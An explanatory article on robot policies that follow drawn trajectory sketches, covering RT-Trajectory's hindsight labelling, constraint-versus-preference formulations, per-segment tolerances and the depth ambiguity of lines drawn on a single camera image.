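# How closely robot policies follow drawn trajectory sketches

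## Robot policies that take a drawn path as their instruction

A robot policy is a learned program that turns camera images and an instruction into robot movements. The instruction is most often a sentence, such as "pick up the can", but some policies take a drawing instead. A person or another program traces a path on the picture from the robot's camera, and the policy uses that path to guide the robot's hand (the end-effector, usually a two-fingered gripper). The path is called a trajectory sketch, and a policy that receives one is called a trajectory-conditioned policy. *LineRides* (2026), a paper on bicycle robots that perform stunts, credits Gu, Kirmani and colleagues with the first such policy for a robot arm, described in *RT-Trajectory*, which Google DeepMind released in November 2023 and which appeared at the ICLR machine-learning conference in 2024.

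For example, a robot arm might have to move a cup across a table from (0, 0) to (60, 0), with positions in centimetres. A vase with a radius of 5 cm stands halfway, centred at (30, 0), so the direct route would run through its middle. On the camera image, the user draws one straight segment from the cup to (30, 20) and another from there to the destination. The drawn path is about 72 cm long instead of 60 and comes within 16.6 cm of the vase's centre.

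The robot could carry the cup along both segments of the line to the centimetre, cut the corner by turning at (30, 12), go round the other side of the vase, or lift the cup over it. All four routes deliver the cup without hitting the vase, but only the first follows the path the user drew. Whether the others count as disobeying depends on what a line means for that policy, which in turn depends on how the policy came to use lines.

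### Learning to act from recordings

RT-Trajectory builds on an earlier Google system described in *RT-1* (Brohan, Brown and colleagues, 2022). At each time step, the RT-1 policy takes the instruction and recent camera images as input and computes a probability for every possible action. It samples one action and the robot carries it out. This repeats three times a second until the policy outputs a "terminate" action or time runs out, which ends the episode. An action consists of seven numbers for the arm (position in three directions, three rotations, and the gripper opening), three for the wheeled base, and a switch between moving the arm, moving the base and stopping. Each number falls into one of 256 bins.

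The policy therefore outputs a series of small actions rather than a path. If moving the cup takes eight seconds, it outputs 24 of them, and the executed path is their combined result.

RT-1 learns these decisions by behaviour cloning, which the textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) treats as ordinary supervised learning: collect demonstrations by an expert, choose a model and a loss function, and fit the model to the expert's actions. The loss is the negative log-likelihood of those actions,

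L = − Σ log π(aₜ | o₁, …, oₜ, c),

where π is the policy, aₜ the action that the demonstrator took at step t, o₁ to oₜ the images up to then, and c the instruction. The sum runs over all steps of all demonstrations. If the policy gives the demonstrator's choice a probability of 0.5, that step adds 0.69 to the loss; at 0.9 it adds 0.11. (The text of *RT-Trajectory* speaks of minimising the log-likelihood, without the "negative". This must be a slip, since the method follows RT-1.)

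A low loss means that the policy predicts the recorded actions well. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) points out that this does not guarantee success, because each action changes what the robot sees next. If a cup drifts two centimetres off course, the resulting images may resemble nothing in the demonstrations. The loss also does not measure the distance between the hand and the drawn line. Classical tracking controllers explicitly minimise the error against a reference path, and Gu and colleagues cite a long literature on them. They chose a learned policy because they wanted it to work from a coarse drawing in an uncertain scene, where an accurate reference path is not available.

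### How RT-Trajectory turns a recording into a sketch

Behavior cloning needs examples that pair an instruction with the right actions, but the existing demonstrations came only with sentences. Gu and colleagues therefore made the sketches afterwards from the robot's records, which is why they call them hindsight sketches.

During a demonstration, a person steers the arm by remote control while the robot logs the position of its hand at every step. The labelling program uses the camera's known placement and optics to convert each logged 3D position into the pixel where the centre of the hand appears. It then joins the pixels from consecutive steps with straight lines on a blank image. This works only if the robot's base and the camera stay still during the demonstration, and Gu and colleagues also assume that the hand stays in view.

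RT-Trajectory uses colour to add time and height to the drawn curve. The red channel stores time as (t+1)/T for step t in an episode of T steps, so the curve brightens from almost no red at the start to full red at the end, showing which way the hand travelled. The green channel stores the hand's height above the robot's base, scaled between its lowest and highest values. For a hand that ranges between 10 and 25 cm, a height of 16 cm becomes 0.4. Only RT-Trajectory (2.5D) includes height. The other version, RT-Trajectory (2D), did worse on unfamiliar tasks because a flat picture does not determine depth.

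A green circle marks where the gripper takes hold of something, and a blue circle marks where it lets go. The program finds these points by comparing the finger position the controller commanded with the one the sensors report. If the fingers can't close as far as commanded, something must be between them.

If someone had demonstrated the detour with the cup, the 2D version would turn the recording into a bent line that gets redder towards the destination, with a green circle where the cup started and a blue one at (60, 0). The sketch would show the hand's path but not the vase, which would appear only in the camera frames.

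RT-1 keeps a history of six camera frames, which an image network condenses into 48 tokens for a Transformer that outputs the action. In the original system, the instruction sentence enters through special layers inside the image network. Gu and colleagues removed the sentence and those layers, and instead stacked the sketch onto each of the six frames as extra colour channels, so the network reads both the camera's colour and the sketch's colour at every pixel. The weights for the added channels start at zero, so the sketch has no effect on the robot's actions at the start of training. Gu and colleagues write that the policy makes its "best effort" to follow the sketch, and all of the sketch's influence on the policy comes from training on the demonstrations. Without the sentence, the sketch is the only input that specifies the task, such as moving the cup and stopping at (60, 0).

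The demonstrations come from the RT-1 project, in which Brohan and colleagues had gathered some 130,000 episodes over 17 months with 13 robots. Gu and colleagues trained on about 73,000, which cover 542 tasks with 17 kitchen items. The tasks fall into eight skills, very unevenly:

| Skill | Number of tasks |
|---|---|
| Move an object near another | 337 |
| Place an object into a receptacle | 84 |
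| Take an object out of a receptacle and put it on the counter | 82 |
| Pick up an object | 17 |
| Stand an object upright | 8 |
| Knock an object over | 8 |
| Open a drawer | 3 |
| Close a drawer | 3 |

The cup and the vase come closest to the first row. Every skill in the list is described by what changes (the can lies on its side, the drawer is open), and no description includes a route.

Robot learning researchers often attach new instructions to old recordings, a practice with a known weakness. *Learning Distance-Conditioned Object Transport for Humanoid Loco-Manipulation from a Single Motion Clip* (2026) explains that relabelling changes the goal but not the recorded action. If a humanoid carried a box past a point on its way elsewhere, the recording doesn't show how to stop there, even when a new label makes that point the goal. Hindsight sketches avoid this problem because the line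 covers the entire recorded motion up to its end, so the two match by construction.

### Who draws the line when the robot is at work

At run time there is no recording to project, so the sketch has to come from elsewhere. Gu and colleagues tried four sources.

A person can draw the path on the current camera image by dragging the mouse, and click to add the gripper markers. If height matters, the user enters height values for chosen points and the program interpolates between them. The two segments round the vase would take a few seconds to draw.

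The path can also come from a video of a person doing the task with their own hand. Software finds 21 landmarks on the hand in each frame, and two on the thumb and two on the index finger stand in for the two fingers of a gripper. A depth map gives their positions in 3D. A person still has to mark the frames where the hand grasps and releases. The resulting lines are more squiggly than the ones used in training.

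Lines generated by a language model, by contrast, are precise and made of straight segments. Gu and colleagues gave the model a description of the objects in view, the robot's limits and the task, and asked it to write code that outputs a series of hand positions. Such positions normally go to a motion planner, which computes the joint movements needed to reach them, but here they were drawn as a path.

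An image generator can also produce the sketch directly from the first camera image and a sentence. Its lines were noisy, and Gu and colleagues show only examples, without reporting success rates.

All of these sketches end up in the same format, which doesn't record where the line came from. A person may have bent the line at (30, 20) to protect the vase, or an image generator may have bent it there by accident, and the two sketches would look alike. Straightening the bend would be a problem only in the first case.

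Later systems keep the drawn path but change how it is made and used. *MolmoAct* (Lee, Duan and colleagues, 2025) is a vision-language-action model, meaning a policy built on a model pretrained on images and text. The user draws at most five connected points on the camera image and also gives a sentence as a second input. The detour round the vase needs three points. In *Topology-Informed Visual Prompting For Vision Language Action Policies* (2026), a program draws the path, with an arrowhead for direction, for example a curve that takes the hand around the post of a rack. In *RoboPrompt* (Zou, Shi and colleagues, 2026), the line shows only the next short stretch of motion. A small model converts it into a draft movement, and a separate policy, which needs no training on sketches, then refines the draft. The training lines are still drawn after the fact, by a program that projects the hand's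 actual future positions onto the image and joins them. Zou and colleagues shift and rescale these lines at random during training because people draw imprecisely.

### Sentences, goal images and drawings of the result

Gu and colleagues explain why one might give a robot a drawn path instead of words or a picture of the goal by comparing instructions along two axes. The first is how much the instruction specifies, from too little to too much. The second is whether it covers only the end state or every state on the way there, which they also describe as the difference between "what to do" and "how to do it".

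| Instruction | How fully specified | What it covers | What it settles in the vase scene |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence ("move the cup to the right") | too little | end state | roughly where the cup ends up |
| Photograph of the finished scene | too much | end state | the exact final place of the cup, together with the background and the light |
| Drawing of the finished scene | in between | end state | the final place of the cup, and the vase if the user draws it |
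| Trajectory sketch | in between | the hand's whole path | the way out to (30, 20) and back |
| Video of the whole task | too much | every state on the way | everything, relevant or not |

The first row needs a qualification, because a sentence can mention a route, as in "go round the far side of the vase". But the instructions in the RT-1 data usually consist of a verb and one or more nouns, so they don't train a policy to follow such phrases. Even a policy trained on richer data would have to interpret instructions that don't specify a distance, such as "keep well clear of the vase". Lee and colleagues found drawn traces more reliable than language for steering their robot, and attributed this partly to the vagueness of ordinary language about magnitudes, scales and endpoints.

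A goal image is exact, but *Spatially Prompted Visual Trajectory Prediction for Egocentric Manipulation* (2026) notes that it requires an example of the completed scene and may mix the intention up with irrelevant details such as the background. *Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning* (2026), a survey from a neighbouring field, makes the same distinction as Gu and colleagues, that a goal image gives a visual endpoint while a full demonstration also gives the intended procedure. A video of the whole task would show the route, but Gu and colleagues consider long videos hard to feed to a policy and hard to learn from. Their compromise is the trajectory sketch, which records the motion in outline and leaves out the rest of the scene.

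A drawing of the finished scene is the instruction most similar to a trajectory sketch, and the easiest to confuse with it. In *RT-Sketch*, Sundaresan, Vuong and colleagues (2024) trained a policy whose instruction is a hand-drawn picture of how the table should look at the end. The paper shares authors with *RT-Trajectory*, including Gu, and its policy is built in almost the same way. The policy uses the RT-1 backbone without the language layers, takes the drawing stacked with the camera frames as input, and learns by behaviour cloning from about 80,000 demonstrations. As in *RT-Trajectory*, the labels are made in hindsight, but from the last frame of each recording instead of the path of the hand. Sundaresan and colleagues drew 500 of these frames by hand, used the drawings to fine-tune a network that converts photographs into line drawings, and generated the rest with the network. They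 call their sketches "scene-centric" and those of *RT-Trajectory* "motion-centric".

A picture of the finished scene can show the vase upright, so a robot that knocks the vase over fails to match it. The picture doesn't specify the cup's route, so a robot that lifts the cup over the vase or passes a centimetre from it still follows the instruction fully. The trajectory sketch specifies the route, including the turn at (30, 20), but doesn't show the vase.

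## The difference between a constraint, a preference and a hint

A policy that cuts the corner at (30, 12) disobeys the instruction if the line is a constraint, but not necessarily if it is a preference or a hint.

Let s be the sketch, x the executed path and J(x) the task objective, the quantity the robot would minimise without a sketch, such as time, distance or the risk of dropping a cup. Let D(x, s) be the deviation, measured here as the largest gap between the two paths in centimetres, though other measures are possible.

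If the line is a constraint, the robot has to

minimise J(x) subject to D(x, s) ≤ ε,

where ε is the tolerance. A path outside the tolerance is no solution, however well it delivers the cup. *InPTC* (2023), a paper on wheeled robots, applies this idea to a planned route. The robot's distance from its planned position must stay below a radius that the user sets, so the robot moves inside a tube around the plan. If the plan keeps a safety margin at least as wide as that radius, staying inside the tube also rules out collisions.

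If the line is a preference, the robot has to

minimise J(x) + w · D(x, s),

where the weight w is the amount of task cost that the robot accepts to avoid one more centimetre of deviation. This formula forbids no path. It only makes paths far from the line more expensive.

If the line is a hint, the robot draws each action from a learned policy,

aₜ ~ π(a | o₁, …, oₜ, s),

which behaviour cloning has fitted to the demonstrations. Neither this formula nor the training loss contains D, and nobody has chosen an ε or a w. The line changes the action probabilities by whatever amount training produced, and the way to find out how much is to give the policy different lines in the same scene. RT-Trajectory belongs here. It would be wrong to think of its sketch as a preference with an unknown weight, because a learned policy doesn't have to behave as if it had one fixed weight. It could follow the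 line to the centimetre on an empty table and ignore it near a drawer.

Classical path-following planners have weights that an engineer can read and change. In *Impact-resistant, autonomous robots inspired by tensegrity architecture* (2025), a planner for a robot made of rods and cables tries every sequence of two actions. It scores each sequence on distance from the path, the angle between the robot's heading and the path, and progress along the path, with a hand-tuned weight for each. The robot carries out the first action of the best sequence, then plans again.

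*AnyUser* (2026), a system that steers household robots with sketches, trains its network with a loss that includes a path term. This term, which has a weight of 0.05, simulates the moves the network predicts and compares the resulting path with the drawn one. The loss trains the network to favor the drawn path, but it doesn't limit what the robot does in a new room.

### How a preference turns into a constraint

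Suppose the task cost is the length of the route, the cup has a radius of 4 cm and must clear the vase, and the robot chooses only the height h at which it turns above the vase. Turning at (30, h) makes the route 2√(900 + h²) cm long and leaves a largest gap of 20 − h cm. A constraint with a tolerance of 5 cm then gives h = 15, because a lower turn shortens the route and the robot therefore uses the full tolerance.

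*Prepare to Turn* (2026) reports the same effect in a learned policy for a four-legged robot. When the researchers dropped the heading requirement and accepted positions within half a metre of each goal, the policy learned to cut corners inside the accepted regions. Its mean traversal time, adjusted for failures, fell by 14–21% on every course. Users who allow a tolerance should therefore expect the robot to deviate within it.

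The table shows where the robot turns under a preference. The penalty counts every centimetre of deviation in the middle column, but only the part beyond 5 cm in the right-hand column.

| Weight w | h if all deviation counts | h if only deviation beyond 5 cm counts |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.4, on either side of the vase | 9.4, on either side of the vase |
| 0.75 | 12.1 | 12.1 |
| 0.9 | 15.1 | 15 |
| 1.0 | 17.3 | 15 |
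| 1.2 | 20 | 15 |

Near the drawn corner, moving the turn one centimetre further out adds 1.11 cm to the route. With any weight above 1.11, the penalty for deviating is larger than the reduction in route length, so the robot keeps the corner exactly. The result in the right-hand column matches that of the 5 cm constraint at a weight of about 0.89 and stays there.

Control engineers call a penalty exact when the penalised problem has the same solution as the constrained one. *Comfort as a Constraint or as a Cost in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which concerns the heating and cooling of buildings, states that a penalty proportional to the violation is exact above a threshold weight, provided that the constrained problem has a solution. *Implementation of soft-constrained MPC for Tracking using its semi-banded problem structure* (2024) gives the same guarantee for tracking controllers.

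The middle column matches the 5 cm constraint at only one weight, which a designer would have to find by trial. Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, show that in some problems no such weight exists. Their example is to minimise cos x for x between 0 and π/2 while keeping sin x at or below some ε. The solution is x = arcsin ε. If the limit is replaced by a penalty c · sin x added to cos x, the minimum is always at one end of the range. For c below 1 it is at x = π/2, whatever the limit, and for c above 1 it is at x = 0, which satisfies the limit by more than necessary.

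They also object that a weight makes it hard to check whether the robot followed the user's instruction. Anyone with the robot's log can check whether the cup stayed within 5 cm of the line, but a weight of 0.9 sets no such limit. A designer who lowers the weight to raise the success rate therefore relaxes the user's instruction in a way that looks like ordinary tuning. Their criticism applies only to requirements that the user refuses to trade away, and they consider a weighted cost appropriate for a real preference.

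### Four cases

*The line runs through an obstacle.* The user draws a straight line from (0, 0) to (60, 0), through the vase. The centre of the cup has to stay 9 cm from the centre of the vase, so no path can stay within the 5 cm tolerance of the line without a collision. If the line is a constraint, the robot must stop or relax the tolerance. *Should Service Requirements Be Scalarized or Constrained When Minimizing Costs?* (2026) proposes making the violation as small as possible first and considering cost only afterwards. That would take the cup round the vase with as little clearance as possible. If the line is a preference, the robot goes round as long as breaking the vase is penalized more than the deviation. If the line is a hint, the outcome is uncertain, because hindsight sketches come from motions that a robot made, and a demonstrator who avoids obstacles never produces a line that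 requires a collision.

If a sketched line passes through a can, most users would want the robot to go around it or ask. But the demonstrations used to train RT-Trajectory include knocking cans over, and in that task the user may want the robot to follow the line into the can.

If a drawn line misses the cup by 3 cm, a robot that treats it as a constraint with a 1 cm tolerance closes its gripper in the wrong place, while one with a 5 cm tolerance may correct the error. A robot that treats the line as a preference can make the correction if the penalty for a failed grasp is greater than 3w, the penalty for deviating by 3 cm. A policy that treats the line as a hint has learned from sketches whose grasp markers sat where the hand actually gripped the object, so it has rarely seen a marker that doesn't match the camera image in this way. The user almost always wants the correction. The exception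 is when two cups are 6 cm apart and the marker is halfway between them, because the robot could then pick up the wrong one.

*The line makes a detour with no visible reason.* Suppose someone takes the vase away and the user still draws the path through (30, 20). If the line is a constraint, the robot must make the detour. If it is a preference, the robot may cut the corner, and it will unless the weight on following the line is large. If it is a hint, the robot follows the detour only as closely as it learned to follow such bends in training. A user who drew the bend on purpose wants the robot to make it.

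Suppose someone pushes the cup 15 cm to the side after the user draws the line but before the robot reaches the cup. If the line is a constraint, the robot moves its hand to the empty spot and then follows the path without the cup. If the line is a preference, the robot can leave it to fetch the cup and return to it afterwards, provided the penalty for failure exceeds the 15w penalty for leaving the line. If the line is a hint, the policy receives a sketch drawn on an old image together with current camera frames, and its training determines which it follows. The user probably wants the robot to fetch the cup and still go round the vase, unless the person moved the cup to keep it.

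In *Online Generation of Collision-Free Trajectories in Dynamic Environments*, Covic and Lacevic (2026) present a method that turns a planned path into a smooth motion. It can compute a new motion from the robot's current state at any moment, but limits how far the result may depart from the original path. For a limited time, it guarantees that the robot can stop safely, provided obstacles move no faster than an assumed speed. They tested it on a real robot with a person as the obstacle.

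### The argument for letting the robot depart from the line

Gu and colleagues meant their policy to have some freedom in how it follows a sketch. They describe the sketch as "coarse" guidance, detailed enough to convey a motion but rough enough for the policy to interpret it based on the camera images.

People don't draw exactly the path they want. *L2D2* (2025), a method for teaching robots through drawings, suggests that even expert users struggle to picture how one robot path would look in two camera images. It corrects the drawings with a few physical demonstrations. *Sketch-to-Skill* (2025), which converts hand-drawn sketches into 3D trajectories, also treats variation between drawings as normal.

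The second premise is that scenes change, so if the drawing and a newer camera image give different positions for the cup, the newer image is correct.

Third, grasping needs local correction. Gu and colleagues note that a pick only a few centimetres off will fail. When the sketches came from videos of human hands, a planner that followed the hand positions exactly had less than half the learned policy's success rate on picks.

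A robot that keeps exactly to the line can fail at tasks that a freer robot completes. RT-Trajectory describes a trial in which the robot, following a sketch generated by a language model, tried to pull a drawer open by its handle and failed. It then went back, gripped the edge of the drawer and pulled it open. A strict tolerance around the drawn grasp would have ruled out the second attempt if the edge lay outside it, although few users would complain about the robot opening the drawer that way.

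Gu and colleagues present this single trial as an example of recovery and don't say how often recovery happens. With sketches from a language model, the planner that followed the positions literally succeeded more often on drawer tasks than the policy did (71% against 60%). These numbers don't show that the freedom to retry made the policy better at opening drawers, though that freedom may still be valuable.

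There is also a theoretical argument for letting a policy depart from the sketch. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) models a person who orders a robot to take actions. The person knows what they want and is more likely to order better actions than worse ones, but sometimes orders the wrong one. One robot carries out every order, while another uses the orders to estimate what the person wants and takes the action that best serves that estimate. Unless the person's orders are always optimal, the second robot does better on average. It must sometimes disobey to do so, because a robot that always obeys can do no better than its orders. The argument applies to sketches because a badly drawn line is a mistaken order.

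The proof assumes that the robot considers the right set of possible wishes, which is hard for a robot that sees the scene only through a camera. The three premises also support less than people may want to conclude from them. Inexact drawing justifies a tolerance about as large as the drawing error, perhaps a few centimetres, but not passing the vase on the other side. A moved cup justifies a new approach to the cup, and grasping justifies corrections near the grasp. None of them justifies cutting the corner on a clear stretch of table where nothing has changed.

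### The argument for holding the robot to the line

The detour with no visible reason is the strongest case for strictness, because the user may know something the camera doesn't show. The table may have wet varnish at (30, 10), or the cup may be full of acid and the user may want to keep it away from a laptop just outside the picture. From the camera image alone, such a detour looks like a mistake.

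Milli and colleagues also analyse this situation, using a robot that follows an order only if the order would be best under at least one of the wishes it considers. If the robot considers only short routes and visible obstacles, it will straighten every bend drawn on an empty table, because no such bend can be best. In their simulations, a robot whose model lacked some of the features that mattered to the person could do worse than one that simply obeyed. A robot whose model included irrelevant features obeyed more often than necessary but still did better than one that always obeyed. They conclude that robots should err on the side of obedience while their models of people remain unreliable. They also describe a check in which the robot obeys for a trial period and records whether it would have followed the person's first order by its own judgement. If it often would not have, its model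 is probably missing something and it should keep obeying.

The second reason for strictness is that other people may rely on the drawn line. Suppose a colleague has seen the drawing and is arranging flowers in the vase. The drawn route keeps the edge of the cup 12.6 cm from the centre of the vase, so the colleague keeps both hands within 12 cm of the centre. If the robot turns at (30, 12), the cup comes within about 7 cm of the centre and hits a hand. The robot would avoid the vase and complete the task, but it would injure the colleague.

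Something similar has happened with warehouse routes, though no injury was reported. *Physical AI for Intralogistics* (2026) describes a mobile robot whose learned navigation policy received a curved route from a planner. The robot strayed from the curve and entered restricted zones that the planner had routed around. Replanning every two seconds was meant to correct the drift. The developers later replaced the curve with a few straight legs between waypoints. Because the robot was driving and its route came from software, the case is weak evidence of how closely a robot arm follows a drawing, but it does show that a learned policy can fail to follow the part of a route that was there for safety.

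RT-Trajectory makes only a "best effort" to follow the sketch. Gu and colleagues list this as a limitation because a user may want stricter enforcement in certain regions, for instance to keep the arm away from fragile objects. They leave sketches that can express different types of constraint to future work. A user who draws a line around a vase therefore has no guarantee that the hand will stay on the line.

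Users can feel more in control when a robot has some freedom to depart from their motion. In *Exploiting Task Tolerances in Mimicry-based Telemanipulation*, Wang, Sifferman and Gleicher (2023) had 20 people steer a robot arm by moving their own hand. In one condition the robot tried to copy the hand exactly. In the other it could adjust its own pose wherever the task allowed, for example by tilting a pen while the tip stayed on the curve. Performance was equal or better with the adjustments, and participants rated the robot as more predictable, more trustworthy and more under their control.

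The result supports letting the robot vary orientation while the person steers position. The pen could tilt by 30 degrees and spin freely, and a full cup could spin about its upright axis, but neither the pen's tip nor the cup had any tolerance in position. The robot never chose a different route from the one the person was steering. Wang and colleagues also cite an earlier study by You and colleagues, in which users accepted less control and less predictable motion only in return for large gains in performance.

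### Tolerance that varies along the path

Each argument is right about a different part of the path, which suggests giving each part its own tolerance. In the vase scene, the robot could have 5 cm of freedom near the cup, so that it can correct the grasp, and 2 cm at the bend. The tolerance can also differ between the two sides of the line, since passing farther from the vase than drawn is usually harmless, while passing closer is what the user wanted to prevent.

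The formula combines the constraint and the preference: minimise J(x) + w · D(x, s), subject to the gap at each point p of the line staying within ε(p). *RangedIK* (2023), the motion program that Wang and colleagues used, handles requirements of this kind. It distinguishes goals with one valid value, goals with a range of equally valid values, and goals with an acceptable range and a preferred value inside it. A drawn line with a tolerance is the third kind, since any position in the range is acceptable but the line itself is best.

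Engineers have reasons beyond safety to avoid making a limit narrow everywhere. *Learning from Demonstration via Spatiotemporal Tubes for Unknown Euler-Lagrange Systems* (2026) varied the width of the tube around a mobile robot's figure-eight route, with ten trials at each width. As the tube widened, tracking error grew roughly in proportion to the width, while the controller's corrective effort fell roughly exponentially. *Convex Risk Bounded Continuous-Time Trajectory Planning and Tube Design* (2023) found that tubes that widened and narrowed along a straight path covered more of the safe space than a tube of constant width along the same path.

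The hard part is deciding where the tolerance should be small, and repeated demonstrations can help. *Learning from demonstration with model-based Gaussian process* (2019) explains that demonstrations of a task vary little where it needs precision, such as when picking up an object, and vary more elsewhere. A robot can therefore track its reference more closely where the demonstrations agree than where they differ.

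Applied to a drawn line, this method would make the robot follow the line too strictly at the grasp. Demonstrations agree there because every demonstrator reached the object, so their average is a good target. A drawing gives only one target, which may be 3 cm off, and a robot that tracks it closely will miss the cup. At the grasp, the robot needs to be precise relative to the cup, with a generous tolerance relative to the line. At the bend round the vase, the method would be too loose. If demonstrators took many different routes around an empty stretch of table, the robot would learn that the route there hardly matters, even if today's user has a reason to care.

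So the user has to specify the tolerance at the bend, as Gu and colleagues propose with their stricter regions. The RT-Trajectory sketch cannot record this tolerance, because none of its colours represents how far the hand may stray from the line.

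## What a line drawn on a camera image leaves open

A line drawn on a single camera image doesn't fix a route in space, so a tolerance around it isn't useful. Each pixel corresponds to a ray from the camera into the scene, and a hand anywhere on that ray appears at the same pixel. A robot can therefore match the drawn line exactly and still take a route the user did not intend.

### One line, two routes

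Suppose the camera looks across the table from 80 cm up, and the spot directly below it is 90 cm in front of the vase. The vase is 15 cm tall, so from this angle it hides the turn at (30, 20). The user turns at (30, 30) instead, where bare table shows behind the vase. That point is 120 cm from the spot below the camera. At a distance of x cm from that spot, the ray through the pixel is

z = 80 · (1 − x/120)

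centimetres above the table. It meets the table at 120 cm. At 90 cm, directly over the vase, it is 20 cm up. A hand on the table behind the vase and a hand 5 cm above the rim therefore share a pixel.

The same is true of the rest of the line. The camera and a drawn segment define a plane, and every path inside that plane falls on the same line in the image. One such path climbs straight from the cup's starting place to the point 20 cm above the vase and then descends to the destination. It is 72 cm long, while the route behind the vase is 85 cm long. The two paths are 36 cm apart at the turn but coincide on the image. Even if the user drew the detour to keep a dripping cup away from the flowers, the robot could carry the cup right over them, and comparing the two lines on the image would show no deviation.

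Smaller errors of this kind matter when the robot grasps something. On the same ray, moving the hand 3 cm towards the camera raises it by 2 cm, which can be enough to miss the rim of a cup.

Gu and colleagues report a case where this ambiguity changed what the robot did. They gave both versions of RT-Trajectory the same 2D line, generated by a language model. The version with height colour lifted the object, while the 2D version pushed it further from the camera. The 2D version can resolve the ambiguity only from the camera frames and its training, and in its training data the robot always moves one object near another at tabletop height.

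### What height colour changed

Gu and colleagues compared the two versions on seven tasks that were not in the training data, using hand-drawn sketches.

| Task | Trials | 2D sketch | Sketch with height colour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Place Fruit (into a container) | 12 | 75% | 75% |
| Upright and Move (stand an object up, then move it) | 6 | 33% | 50% |
| Move within Drawer | 6 | 67% | 100% |
| Restock Drawer (put a snack in an empty slot) | 12 | 92% | 67% |
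| Pick from Chair | 8 | 0% | 38% |
| Fold Towel | 4 | 75% | 75% |
| Swivel Chair (push an office chair round) | 10 | 0% | 70% |
| All tasks | 58 | 50% | 67% |

The trial numbers are the numbers of scenes that Gu and colleagues list for each task. A caption in the paper gives 64 trials per policy, but the published totals match 29 and 39 successes out of 58.

Pick from Chair fits the geometry best. The robot had never picked anything up at the height of a chair seat, and Gu and colleagues explain that the 2D version could not infer the right height from the line. But the difference is only three successes in eight trials against none. If the two versions were equally good, a gap that wide would appear by chance in about one comparison in five. For Restock Drawer, where the 2D version did better by 11 successes to 8, the probability is about one in three. Only the gap on Swivel Chair is hard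 to explain by chance, with a probability of about 3 in 1,000.

The choice of sketches also favoured the version with height. For each scene, Gu and colleagues tried different sketches on a spare policy trained with height colour and kept the first one that worked, or the last one if none did. They then tested the 2D version on lines that had mostly worked with height colour. Someone drawing specifically for the 2D version might have found lines that suited it better.

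Height colour made less difference when the sketches came from other sources. With sketches from videos of human hands, the version with height opened 90% of drawers and the 2D version 60%, over ten trials each. With sketches from a language model, both versions scored 89% on picking and 60% on drawers, although the language model had generated the positions in three dimensions.

Users can sometimes get around the ambiguity by drawing differently. To have the robot put an apple on a high stand, Gu and colleagues recommend a line that rises to a higher peak before coming down to the target. This convention is specific to the policy, and users have to learn it by trial. The line is also no longer simply the path they would have drawn unprompted.

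### What else the line leaves out

The sketch shows the position of the hand's centre but not its orientation. The line is the same whether the hand keeps a cup upright or tips it over halfway along. The policy has to infer the hand's rotations from the camera images and its training. The language model that generated some of the sketches computed full hand poses, but the drawing step kept only the positions.

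The line's red colouring shows where the hand moved slower or faster, but not how long the whole motion took. Whether the robot carries the cup across in 8 seconds or 16, the point it reaches halfway through the motion has a red value of 0.5. Someone who wants a full cup moved slowly can't specify that with the line.

The sketch doesn't show the rest of the arm either. RT-Trajectory's robot has its camera on its head, so the arm reaches into the picture from the camera's side. It has to reach past the vase to put the hand at (30, 30). Suppose the elbow is 25 cm above the table and 60 cm out from the spot below the camera, and the forearm slopes down to the hand, 120 cm out. At the vase the forearm is 12.5 cm above the table, below the rim, so it knocks the vase over even though the hand follows the line. The arm has seven joints and a hand pose takes only six numbers, so the elbow can often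 swing aside without moving the hand, but the sketch doesn't indicate which arm posture the user would accept. Gu and colleagues list the restriction to hand motions as a limitation and suggest whole-body control as future work.

Finally, the sketch doesn't change after it is drawn on the first image. If someone then puts a glass on the route, the line runs through the glass. The method also assumes that the camera stays still. If the camera in the vase scene tilts by one degree, the pixel at the turn corresponds to a point on the table about 4.5 cm from the original one.

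### Five points for a whole motion

MolmoAct's traces leave out parts of the route as well as its depth. Both the training labels and the user's drawing are limited to five points. To make the labels, Lee and colleagues used an image-and-text model to locate the robot's gripper in every frame of a recording, so they didn't need the camera geometry that RT-Trajectory requires. For each frame, they kept the gripper's current point, its final point and up to three points between them, evenly spaced in time.

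Suppose a recording has 40 steps, and the hand moves straight ahead except for a swing around an obstacle between steps 22 and 28. The label for the first frame keeps steps 0, 10, 20, 30 and 40. All five lie on the straight stretches, so the label is a straight line that omits the detour.

The labels for later frames start from the hand's new position, so the kept points shift. The label for step 8 uses the hand's positions at steps 8, 16, 24, 32 and 40, and the position at step 24 puts a corner in the line. The label for step 16 uses steps 16, 22, 28, 34 and 40. The hand leaves the straight route at step 22 and rejoins it at step 28, so the label is straight again, six steps before the swing begins. Whether a short detour appears in MolmoAct's training labels depends on the frame.

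Users who draw their own trace can put the five points where they like. A pointed detour on an otherwise straight route uses all five: the start, the place where the hand turns off, the tip, the place where it rejoins the route, and the end. A detour around a rectangular tray has two outer corners instead of one tip, which makes six points, so the user has to cut one of the corners.

Lee and colleagues call these traces "unambiguous", which is fair compared with a sentence such as "a bit to the left", but each point has only two image coordinates. MolmoAct produces a description of depth before it plans a motion of its own. That description covers visible surfaces, such as the table and the vase, and not the height at which the hand should pass over them. The formula for steering by a drawn trace leaves out the depth description, because the model there predicts the action from the marked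 image and the written instruction.

### Adding the missing dimension

The easiest remedy for the user is to add heights to the drawing, as RT-Trajectory allows. This doesn't require another camera, but the user has to judge heights in centimetres from a picture. Near the turn at (30, 30), each centimetre of height error moves the point the pixel represents by 1.5 cm along the table. The colour scale for height can also lose information. If its lowest and highest values are set separately for each motion, lifts of 10 cm and 20 cm both peak at full green. Using fixed bounds for all motions would avoid that.

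Drawing in two images removes the ambiguity geometrically. In a view from directly above, the route behind the vase is a bent line and the route over the vase is a straight one. Zhi, Zhang and Johnson-Roberson (2023), in *Instructing Robots by Sketching*, call this approach diagrammatic teaching. A pixel in one view corresponds to the ray

f(d) = o + ω · d,

where o is the camera's position, ω the direction of the pixel and d the distance along the ray. For each moment of the motion, their program estimates which pixels in each view the hand is likely to occupy, traces rays from those pixels, and keeps the places where rays from the two views pass within a set distance of each other. It then fits a distribution of smooth 3D paths to those places and can start a path from wherever the hand currently is.

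The user has to draw more, and more carefully. In the simulated tests, users drew three sketches in each view. The program also needs the position of each camera, which it can get from a printed marker in the scene or by matching features between photographs. It pairs points in the two drawings by the fraction of the motion that has passed, so if a user slows down at a bend in only one drawing, the paired rays come from different moments of the motion. *L2D2* found that even expert users struggle to picture one path in two images, which is another reason to expect mismatches.

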